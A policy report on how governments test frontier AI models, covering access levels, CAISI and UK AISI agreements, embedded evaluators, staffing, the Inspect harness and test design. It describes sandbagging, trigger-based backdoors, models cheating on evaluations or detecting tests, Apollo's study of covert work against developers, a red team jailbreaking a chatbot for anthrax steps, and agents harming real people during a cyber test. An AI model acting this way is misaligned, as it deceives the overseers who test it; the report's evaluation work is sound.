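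*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends contracts that require data destruction and set a date on which access expires. Those terms suit a private contractor better than a government institute, which needs transcripts to defend its findings and compare one model with the next. A reasonable compromise would let the institute keep its scores and selected transcripts under its own security rules. It would also keep the tested version available for some months so that another team could repeat a disputed result.

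The right to publish is harder to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic has since begun to base publication rights on how much access evaluators get. Evaluators with a narrow assignment need its approval to publish. Those with more access can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly.

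A government institute should insist on at least the right to publish its findings, subject to narrow redactions. It also needs to be free to warn other parts of government immediately, even about findings that the public report has to leave out. Hurel and colleagues propose that contracts require testers to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. An institute can agree to this as long as it may also tell others.

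The model may also change after the institute has tested it. Charnock and colleagues warn that even 20 business days is long enough for the tested version to end up too different from the one customers receive. The developer should record exactly which version it supplied and report later changes. The agreement should list the changes that require a new test, including further training and new tools. After a minor change, the institute could repeat 20 of the 100 virology problems. After a major one, it should get its full testing time again, since otherwise a developer could satisfy the agreement by handing over an early, weaker version.

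### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues sorted these forms of access into three levels. The last column of the table applies them to the virology example.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What it can show about the low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Sensitive topics included in or excluded from training, system prompt, company statements about its own tests, description and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether refusals explain it |
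| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter responses | AL1 plus tool and run settings, detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Whether better elicitation or a little training brings out more ability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations and other internals, freely designed training, direct access to the filters | AL2 plus breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, design of the agent software, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Whether the model's internal activity points to sandbagging |

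Engineers call AL1 black-box access because testers see the model's inputs and outputs but nothing in between. A tester with everything in the AL1 row could still answer the most common question about a low score, which is whether the model refused. But AL1 testers cannot be very confident that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

AL2 (grey-box access) narrows that gap and gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve, but testers may still miss some faults. For example, a model could have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find the backdoor from outside. AL3 (white-box access) offers the best chance of finding such a fault, or of catching a model that keeps underperforming even after fine-tuning. Testers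 cannot tell at any of these levels whether a high score would translate into a real attack.

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 corresponds to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods, and that companies must give at least AL1. This is their interpretation, because the Code does not list what each standard includes. For instance, they infer that testers should get versions with the fewest safeguards before release because the Code requires those versions for monitoring after release. They also warn that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply. The Code covers outside evaluators in general, so it does not entitle any particular government institute to access a model.

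Two parties can agree to "AL1 access" and mean different things by it. Charnock and colleagues include the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1. The RUSI version, by Hurel and colleagues, adopts the same three levels but puts both items in AL2. An institute that accepted the RUSI version of AL1 would lose two of its best means of recognising a refusal. The contract should therefore list each item by name and use the level only as a label.

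Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for large gains in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. But nobody knows how large the gain is until someone has tested the model. A better agreement would start every new frontier model at AL1, or at AL2 if the developer intends to publish the weights, and give the institute the right to move up when its first results are ambiguous. In the example, the model's score stayed at ten without safeguards even though it did very well on ordinary biology, which should be enough for the institute to move up to AL2.

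### What the American and British institutes obtain

CAISI has the widest set of agreements that a government has announced. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and on 5 May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

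The agreements let the center evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part, so the small civilian center can draw on secret knowledge about attackers. These evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who work on AI and national security.

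By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That figure seems to include tests done after release, so the number of pre-release evaluations may be much lower. Some models may also have arrived with their safeguards intact, and a low score on those would mean little. NIST does not state how many days the testers get, whether they can fine-tune a model or see its reasoning, or what the renegotiation changed. Members of Congress could start with those questions to judge whether the agreements are adequate.

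Hurel and colleagues report that UK AISI, which relies on similar voluntary arrangements, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. For work on safeguards, the British and American institutes have been able to do much more than ask the models questions. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, along with details of how the safeguards work, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign. Charnock and colleagues count this access as part of the current state of the art, which puts it at AL2.

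But the same British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although AL1 calls for four weeks. Developers seem more willing to give governments deep access to their filters than a long time with a model. This is understandable, because a filter test finds faults that the company can fix before launch, while a long capability test may delay the launch. The preference is awkward for governments, because filters offer little protection once outsiders have the weights.

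### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft. Someone could steal the weights, or a rival could use the model's answers to train its own, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to distill OpenAI's models. Deeper access increases the risk. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's internal structure. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to read a model's internals as a high risk for theft and consider the ability to alter the model the most dangerous form of access overall.

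The ratings are only indicative, and some of the threats remain hypothetical. One real case dates from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without enough protection for the files, and the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a reason not to hand out the weights, which testers seldom need. Developers can provide most of what AL1 and AL2 include through an interface while keeping the weights on their own servers, and testers can do more sensitive work at the developer's offices.

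Trade secrets are a related problem, because documents about training data and methods could help a competitor. An evaluator who works for several companies may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Other industries handle this with confidentiality agreements, reading rooms, accounts that expire, and rules that limit each tester's access to what the task requires. A public institute has the advantage of not selling AI, but a company may still worry about leaks or about what a foreign government would do with its methods.

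A tester might also misuse the model. A helpful-only version of a model that is good at hacking could be used for cyberattacks, and fine-tuning can make it more dangerous. Vetting testers and logging every session reduce this risk. Government staff with security clearances are easier to vet than most outsiders, which is a reason to give a government institute more access than a private evaluator. This argument is weaker if the tester belongs to an agency that might want to use the model itself.

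A more ordinary objection is that providing access takes staff time. Staff have to prepare the special versions, answer questions and fix the connection when it fails, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person and standard terms, such as the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, so that the parties do not have to renegotiate everything. A standing agreement covering all of a developer's future frontier models would save even more work.

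The hardest objection to answer is that testing can delay a launch. A developer that waits four weeks may lose customers to one that does not. Testing can begin on checkpoints while training continues, and access to token probabilities or good documents lets testers learn more each day. Testers still need both enough time and deep enough access, because more of one cannot always make up for too little of the other. A common minimum period for all developers would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. Voluntary agreements cannot guarantee one, so a law would help more with this objection than with any other.

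Charnock and colleagues also point out that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, and take this as a sign that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. This is not very convincing, because companies have mostly offered short and shallow access. The paper's better evidence is that developers have, at one time or another, let outsiders fine-tune models, see token probabilities and control how a model picks tokens. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly within the companies' reach.

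The RUSI paper gives this conclusion some support, even though Google helped to fund it and staff of frontier developers took part in its workshops. It argues for protections matched to each kind of access rather than a blanket restriction. Its analysis covers private evaluators but not government regulators, so a public institute would have to adapt it, above all its treatment of record retention.

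### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, where they could follow a model's development and see how the company uses it internally. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Evaluators inside a company could learn things that a test before launch cannot reveal. In the virology example, they could check whether the score fell at a particular stage of training and ask the engineers what they had changed.

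Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

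METR's arrangement looks more independent. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require the kind of narrow redactions described above.

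In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assignment, they can use checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, which comes close to the sandbagging question. It will have training data and records of flagged behaviour that no outside tester could gather in a week. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is better described as debugging help than as oversight.

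No government body is among the evaluators that the two companies have named. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments should set standards for independent evaluators, ensure that evaluators have funding and sufficient access, and have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic also supports model testing by governments and has said that in the long run the money for embedded evaluators should come from pooled or government sources. In these statements, however, Anthropic does not offer to embed staff from a public institute in the company.

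As a result, a private nonprofit may now see more of Anthropic's internal work than either government does. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom bank regulators station in the largest banks. METR's access is comparable, but it lacks an inspector's authority. A bank inspector is there under the law and reports to a regulator that can act on the findings, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw.

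Governments might hesitate to send their own people even if a company invited them. CAISI's $10 million a year would not pay for permanent teams at five developers, and engineers may speak less freely to an official than to a fellow researcher. A cheaper step would be for the government's access agreement to let its institute read the embedded evaluators' full reports, including the redacted passages, and question them in private. The institute would still have to run its own biology and cyber tests, but it could choose them better if it knew where the evaluators had found something odd.

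## Staffing a government evaluation team

An institute gains little from good access to a model if its staff cannot make use of that access. People who can fine-tune a frontier model or judge its answers to virology questions are scarce, and developers pay them far more than governments do. An institute also tends to need all these specialists in the same few weeks.

### The work behind one test

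Before a test, the staff who deal with the developer settle which version of the model the team will receive and when. Afterwards, they report the findings to the company and press it to fix the problems. They need enough technical knowledge to notice when a company offers less access than it seems to, such as "AL1 access" without the chain of thought.

Machine-learning engineers then connect the model to the institute's software and elicit its capabilities, which takes persistence. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI specialists asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same red team, a group that attacks systems to find weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

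An engineer can extract a dangerous recipe from a model but usually cannot judge it. A biologist or chemist has to decide whether it would work and whether it solves a problem that stops real amateurs. Cyber specialists build the networks that the model attacks and estimate how hard the task is for a person. One of the institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Without that comparison, a minister would learn little from the model's score. The institute planned early on to have engineers and specialists work side by side. Job notices posted by the defence laboratory Dstl in January 2024 promised research engineers in every research team.

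Statisticians decide how many attempts the testers need. They also work out whether a difference between two models is more than luck, for example when one model solves 10 problems out of 100 and its successor solves 16. Infrastructure engineers keep thousands of runs going and save the records.

Security engineers protect the model from theft and keep it from acting outside the test. An institute may not notice it has too few until something goes wrong. After AI agents acted against real people during a cyber test, UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. Several of its teams then worked on security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most evaluation work could not resume until around the end of September.

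Liaison staff with security clearances gather what the intelligence agencies know about attackers and share sensitive findings with them. Other staff turn the results into advice for ministers. At UK AISI, much of this work falls to the director, who leads on policy, national security and operations, while a chief research officer leads on the science. The Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, describes the two as equal leaders. Sharing the leadership is sensible because few people could do both jobs well, but the advert does not say who decides when the two disagree about a finding.

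### Headcount, money and vacancies

Published staff figures are easy to misread because they cover different groups. In May 2026, the New York Times reported that UK AISI had "roughly 100 employees", while the Civil Service advert a month later put the total at about 200. The smaller figure probably covers only technical staff, whom the advert puts at over 100. The rest work on policy, operations, delivery and national security.

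| Body | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 | June 2026 | Technical staff |
| UK AISI | About 200 | June 2026 | All staff |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | June 2026 | Funding per financial year |
| UK AISI | £120 million | October 2026 | Additional investment, period not stated |
| UK AISI | One, not in research | November 2026 | Advertised vacancies |
| CAISI | $10 million a year | November 2026 | Federal allocation |
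| EU AI Office | More than 140 | May 2024 | Planned staff, including lawyers and economists |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | November 2024 | Budget at launch |

The British budget is about £330,000 per staff member, more than double the top pay of an ordinary specialist, so salaries account for only part of it. The extra £120 million announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is nearly two years of the existing budget, but would add only £30 million a year if spread over four years.

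In July the AI Security Institute described itself as "scaling quickly", but its careers page listed no technical vacancies on 23 November. The institute may have filled its posts, or it may not have started recruiting with the new money.

CAISI's size is harder to measure. AP calls it "tiny" and reports departures but gives no headcount. The European and Canadian figures are plans from 2024 and do not show how many people test models today. The EU total covers the whole AI Office, including many staff who write guidance or supervise companies. A better comparison would be how many people at each institute ran a test on a frontier model in the past year, but none of these bodies publishes that number.

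### Pay and recruitment

UK AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The civil service has little room to pay more. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* describes a post that sets AI strategy for the entire civil service and pays at most £18,000 above that limit.

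The AI Security Institute gets round the normal pay scales by adding a "technical talent allowance" to base salary. It says it also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into a pension. That contribution is generous, but it may not attract a 25-year-old who plans to stay for two years.

The work itself is probably a stronger attraction, because staff can test unreleased models from several companies and publish research without supporting a product. The leader of the red team, a 25-year-old American, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay.

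Governments that hire slowly can lose people who would have accepted the salary. AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British civil servants normally have to be hired through open competition, which takes much longer. The commission regulates this process, and in 2024 the institute asked it for help.

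The commission may exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify it. It gave the institute "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for certain kinds of role without seeking approval for each one. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results, raised the limit, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. Other governments could copy this fairly easily, although the commission is describing its own success and does not report how much time the scheme saved.

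Some staff describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay. Geoffrey Irving was still chief scientist in June, but by November the careers page listed him as former chief scientist. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. An institute should plan for such departures. It can put at least two people on every important test and record why the team dropped a task or distrusted a score, because a successor can't recover those reasons from the code.

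Restrictions on later employment are a harder remedy to get right, because a long ban on joining a developer would deter the people an institute most wants to hire. On 17 November the Civil Service Commission published a review of the British rules on jobs after government. It covered senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers, but developers may be just as interested in a mid-ranking engineer who knows the government's unpublished tests. At a minimum, anyone discussing a job with a developer should immediately stop working on that developer's models.

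### Clearances and nationality

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. The exception for technical staff matters because there are few frontier researchers in the world, and an institute that hired only citizens would rule out many of them.

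Security vetting further narrows the pool of candidates. The two lower levels of British vetting, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the highest of the three, usually requires ten. An engineer who moves from California for a two-year posting could therefore become eligible for Security Clearance at about the time the posting ends.

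Clearance also takes time for those who qualify. By September 2026, about 250 prospective employees of the American cyber agency CISA were waiting for clearance, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. CISA does different work from CAISI, but a testing centre that wants cleared engineers will probably face similar delays.

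An institute should organise its work so that only some of it needs clearance. At UK AISI, for example, not every post requires it. New recruits can build tools and run unclassified tests while a smaller cleared group handles the intelligence about attackers. That group can often tell the others what to test, such as a particular laboratory step, without revealing how it knows that the step matters. The government can also lend cleared staff from its intelligence agencies, and allies can second staff to each other. This fails if nobody in the cleared group understands the models, so an institute should start vetting its long-serving engineers well before it needs them there.

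### Conflicts of interest and the removal of Collin Burns

Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. UK AISI's leaders have included former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Selling removed Hogarth's conflict of interest, but few people could afford to give up such a large potential gain.

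In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A department official gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose someone else and "decided to move in a different direction". That account gives no reason for the change, so it does not contradict the Post's report.

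The concern about Burns was legitimate. A director influences how hard testers press a company and what they publish, and may favour former colleagues without intending to. Other developers might doubt the findings even if he were fair. Recusing himself would also have been awkward, because he had worked for two of the five developers with which CAISI now has agreements.

But before offering him the job, the department could have seen from his CV that he had worked at Anthropic. It could then have asked about shares and decided whether another official could handle the companies he had worked for. If not, it could have turned him down privately. Removing him after the appointment was probably the worst way to deal with the problem, because employees at other developers learned that they might give up a well-paid job and lose the new one within a week.

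The centre also lost a director with inside knowledge of two developers. His replacement, Chris Fall, knew how to manage research, having run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. A small centre can hardly build up experience while its leadership keeps changing, though it would be unfair to blame all of this on the Burns affair.

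A better rule would treat engineers and directors differently. Both should disclose their interests before they receive an offer and sell any shares in companies the institute tests. An engineer could then avoid testing a former employer's models for a year or two and work on the others. A director cannot avoid a major developer so easily, so a recent job there should count heavily against a candidate, though it need not disqualify them.

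### What to buy and what to keep

An institute can contract out much of its routine engineering, including software maintenance and help with long series of evaluation runs. It can also pay outsiders to test its security by attacking its computer systems. National laboratories can supply cleared scientists and secure buildings that would take a small institute years to acquire. Other evaluators have narrower skills. METR, as CEPA notes, specialises in testing whether models can replicate themselves autonomously, and Apollo Research specialises in deception.

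METR and Apollo now also work with developers on the same kinds of model. A government that hires either one should ask what other work it does for the developer whose model is being tested, and should not pay it to check its own earlier conclusions. The government should also own the tests it pays for, or it may have to buy them again when the contract ends.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to enlarge the market of domestic testing firms. UK AISI would help define what a firm must be able to do, and the national accreditation service would certify those that meet the standard, giving the government a list of suppliers. That could work for routine tests with settled methods. It is less promising for frontier models, where methods change quickly and a certificate could soon be out of date. Writing the requirements would also take time from the technical staff whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn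 against overstretching.

Some work has to stay with public employees. They should choose the questions, hold the secret test material and the intelligence behind it, negotiate with developers, and decide what the results mean for a release. They also need to keep running some tests themselves so they can judge the contractors' work. Logan Koepke of the technology non-profit Upturn asked AP what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Much of that role is to do this work, because an evaluator whom the company can dismiss cannot take responsibility for it.

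### How many people a test takes

Suppose a government expects eight frontier releases a year and tests each one in cyber, biology and chemistry, with three people per domain for four weeks.

8 releases × 3 domains × 3 people × 4 weeks = 288 person-weeks

At UK AISI, leave, public holidays, training and volunteering days take up more than eight weeks a year, and illness takes up additional time. If each person works 40 weeks a year, 288 person-weeks of work require about seven people.

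Each test needs nine people at once, so a team of seven could not do this work even if releases were spaced perfectly through the year. If two models arrive together, the institute needs 18.

Some of the eight tests will almost certainly overlap. If they started on random dates, they would all avoid overlapping only if each of the seven gaps between start dates were at least four weeks long. The chance of that is (1 − 28/52) to the power of 8, or about 0.2 per cent. There is roughly an even chance that three tests would run at once at some point in the year, which would take 27 people. Real release dates are not random, and companies that watch each other's launches may well bunch them more closely.

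| Assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Average staff needed | Staff needed for two tests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 288 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Twelve releases instead of eight | 432 | 10.8 | 18 |
| Two weeks per test instead of four | 144 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Five people per domain instead of three | 480 | 12 | 30 |
| Five domains instead of three | 480 | 12 | 30 |

Shortening the tests to two weeks halves the annual work but does not lower the peak, because the chance of at least one overlap in a year is still about 92 per cent. Adding domains means paying for more specialists, since a chemist cannot stand in for a network specialist. Eight releases a year may also be too few. DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, which is about 12 a year since it opened. Some of those tests may have taken place after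 release or been much smaller than the ones in this example.

A team of 18 would have 720 person-weeks a year and spend 288 of them on release tests. It could use the rest to write new tests, repeat doubtful results and do the research that attracts good staff. Managers must be able to call people back from that work at short notice. Cleared contractors could cover a third simultaneous test if the institute had vetted and trained them beforehand.

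The team also needs people to support its 18 testers. A modest allowance would be six tool-builders, three infrastructure and security engineers, two statisticians, two liaison officers with security clearance, and three people to deal with developers and brief ministers. That brings the total to 34, without anyone to research safeguards or test how agents behave when nobody has asked them to do harm.

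It also doesn't allow for new requests from politicians. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Unless the institute hires more people for this, its testers will probably have to do some of the work.

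If all 34 earned UK AISI's £145,000 maximum and the employer added 29 per cent for pensions, they would cost about £6.4 million a year before other payroll costs. That is about $8.5 million, or a tenth of UK AISI's annual funding. The same bill would leave CAISI $1.5 million of its allocation for computing and everything else.

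## Building the tools and paying for the computing

Besides salaries, an institute has to pay for software, test material and computing. Software is the smallest cost, because UK AISI gives away much of the software it builds. Test material takes more staff time than a newcomer might expect, because an institute has to keep replacing it. Computing is the hardest cost to predict, because changing one setting can multiply the bill by ten.

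### The test harness

A test harness is software that gives a model tasks, runs the tools the model uses, records every step and scores the result. UK AISI released its harness, Inspect, as open-source software in 2024, so other governments can use and modify it for free.

In Inspect, a task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, as UK AISI's *Tutorial* explains. The dataset holds the questions and usually the right answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer marks it.

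One of the tutorial's examples uses a question about how to store passwords securely. The solver sends the model the question once, with an instruction to be brief. A good reply could take many forms, so the scorer gives the reply and a reference answer to a model, which judges whether they match.

For a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver is a loop in which the model reasons about the problem, runs a command on an isolated machine, reads the output and tries again. In the tutorial's version, the model may submit up to three answers, and the run ends after 30 messages. The scorer only has to check whether the submitted text contains the flag.

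Minor settings can change the result substantially. Unless the tester names another grader, the model under test grades its own written answers, which is a poor method for a government test. A limit of 30 messages would end a long network attack soon after it began. Two institutes could run the same task in Inspect and get different scores, so they need to exchange their settings along with their results.

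UK AISI reported in June 2026 that Apollo Research had dropped its own harness after trying Inspect for three months, and that other government institutions had adopted Inspect. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. The main benefit for allies is that one institute can send another a test that runs without being rewritten. But a fault in Inspect could affect every institute that uses it at once.

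A harness also needs supporting infrastructure, which UK AISI describes in its Engineering Playbook. The institute needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a machine and data for each researcher, and enough chips to host the largest open-weight models. It also needs a gateway that records each call to a developer's model and controls the cost. A small institute should set up that gateway early, because a faulty loop can cost a lot of money overnight.

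### Questions, cyber ranges and expert marking

The ready-made tests are useful for practice, but an institute needs private tasks for results it plans to rely on. UK AISI has a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks, each of which tests a specific skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and eight an expert with ten or more years in the field. With only eight expert tasks, the test is least precise at the level that matters most to a government, because solving one more task raises a model's score there by 12.5 percentage points.

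Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills. UK AISI's 32-step range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four connected networks. Its builders planted weaknesses that the model has to exploit in sequence, starting from a first foothold. They have to check that the range can be solved, since a broken step would stop every model at the same place. The institute's ranges do not yet include active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so success shows what a model could do to a weakly defended network.

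In biology and chemistry, the cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. The AI Security Institute has private sets in both subjects that cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Human experts averaged 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. These baselines help interpret a model's score, but their value depends on who took the test. The institute's experts had PhDs or equivalent professional experience, which could mean four years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know little about laboratory work, so beating this average is weaker evidence of laboratory expertise than it seems.

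Baselines for long tasks cost much more. If five experts each spent the estimated 20 hours on The Last Ones, that single task would take 100 hours of skilled work.

A model that can answer short questions may not be able to guide somebody through an experiment, so the AI Security Institute developed long-form tasks, in which the model plans a piece of scientific work and gives a user instructions. Experts write the marking guidance beforehand, and software applies it. The institute considers human uplift studies the gold standard. These measure how much better people do a task with the model's help, but they are slow and expensive. It would be sensible to use long-form tasks on every model and save uplift studies for the few results that could change a release decision.

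### Checking the graders and reading the transcripts

An automated grader is a model that marks another model's answers. RAND found that graders given a single rubric, or marking guide, had an average error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than simpler graders. The best version did at least as well as a small trial group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. This does not show that software can judge a chemical procedure as well as a chemist.

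Experts should mark a sample of the answers without seeing the automated grader's marks. If there are 500 answers, they might take 50 at random and add any that were hard to grade automatically. The direction of the grader's mistakes matters more than the average difference between the two sets of marks, because a grader that often marks workable recipes as useless is dangerous even if it is right about everything else.

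Staff also have to find out why a model failed. The record of a run, called a transcript, may show that a tool was broken or that the model refused. Few teams can read thousands of transcripts, so UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, which searches them with small programs called scanners. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes separate scanners for refusals, signs that the model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use tools the testers did not supply.

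The institute advises evaluators to read some transcripts themselves before they design a scanner, and then to compare its findings with human judgements. They should also check what the scanner missed. If it reports 40 refusals in 1,000 runs, someone needs to read a sample of the other 960.

Transcripts can also show that a high score is false. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the American centre used such tools to find and fix cases in which models cheated on its tests. The centre contributed what it learned to a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators. Such cooperation is easy to continue even when governments disagree about access, because it does not require anyone to share an unreleased model.

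### How test sets wear out

A test stops being useful when the best models solve nearly all of it. The UK AI Security Institute's narrow cyber suite is close to that point. The institute normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit keeps the suite usable for comparing models, but the results understate what the models can do.

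Answers can also leak into training data. Public test sets such as those in Inspect Evals are the most exposed, because anyone collecting training data from the internet may pick them up. Private questions can leak through a developer's logs. To check for leaks, testers can write 50 new questions of similar difficulty. If a model gets 90 per cent of the old questions right but only 60 per cent of the new ones, it was probably trained on the old ones.

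An ambiguous question or a broken tool lowers a model's score, while a loophole raises it. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so loopholes are common even in tests by an experienced team. For written questions, AISI usually has people or AI systems answer a draft, revises it, and repeats this two or three times, according to its early account of the method. Errors in the reference answers can also reveal a leak. If five of 100 are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly should score 95, and a score of 100 suggests that the model has seen the reference answers.

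The main cost of replacement is staff time. In line with the staffing example, suppose a specialist costs $250,000 a year and works 40 weeks, which comes to $6,250 per week worked.

- 100 new biology questions, at two days each including review, take 40 person-weeks and cost $250,000.
- 96 new cyber tasks, at a week each, take 96 person-weeks and cost $600,000.
- One new cyber range, built by three people in 12 weeks, takes 36 person-weeks and costs $225,000.

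Replacing all three would take 172 person-weeks, or 40 per cent of the 432 person-weeks that the team of 18 testers had left after its release tests. An institute could do this every second year, but hardly after every release.

| Type of test set | Example | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Inspect Evals | Anyone can repeat the result | Developers can train on it |
| Private | UK AISI's biology questions | Results the institute relies on | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
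| Classified | The NSA's cyber benchmarks | Questions based on intelligence about attackers | Few people can run, review or share it |

A new institute should start with public test sets, because an unexpected score on a familiar test often means the institute's own setup is wrong. It can then build private sets for its release tests. Classified sets make sense only where secret information changes the question. Staff cannot send a classified question to a developer's ordinary server, so they also need a classified environment to run the model in.

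### How computing budgets change the result

A model working on a long task uses tokens to reason, try commands and correct mistakes. Testers usually cap how many it can use. UK AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* showed that a low cap can make a model look much worse at hacking than it is.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Each model made five attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five of the models also attacked The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens.

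Models solved about 8 per cent of the narrow tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap, so even those scores were lower bounds. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

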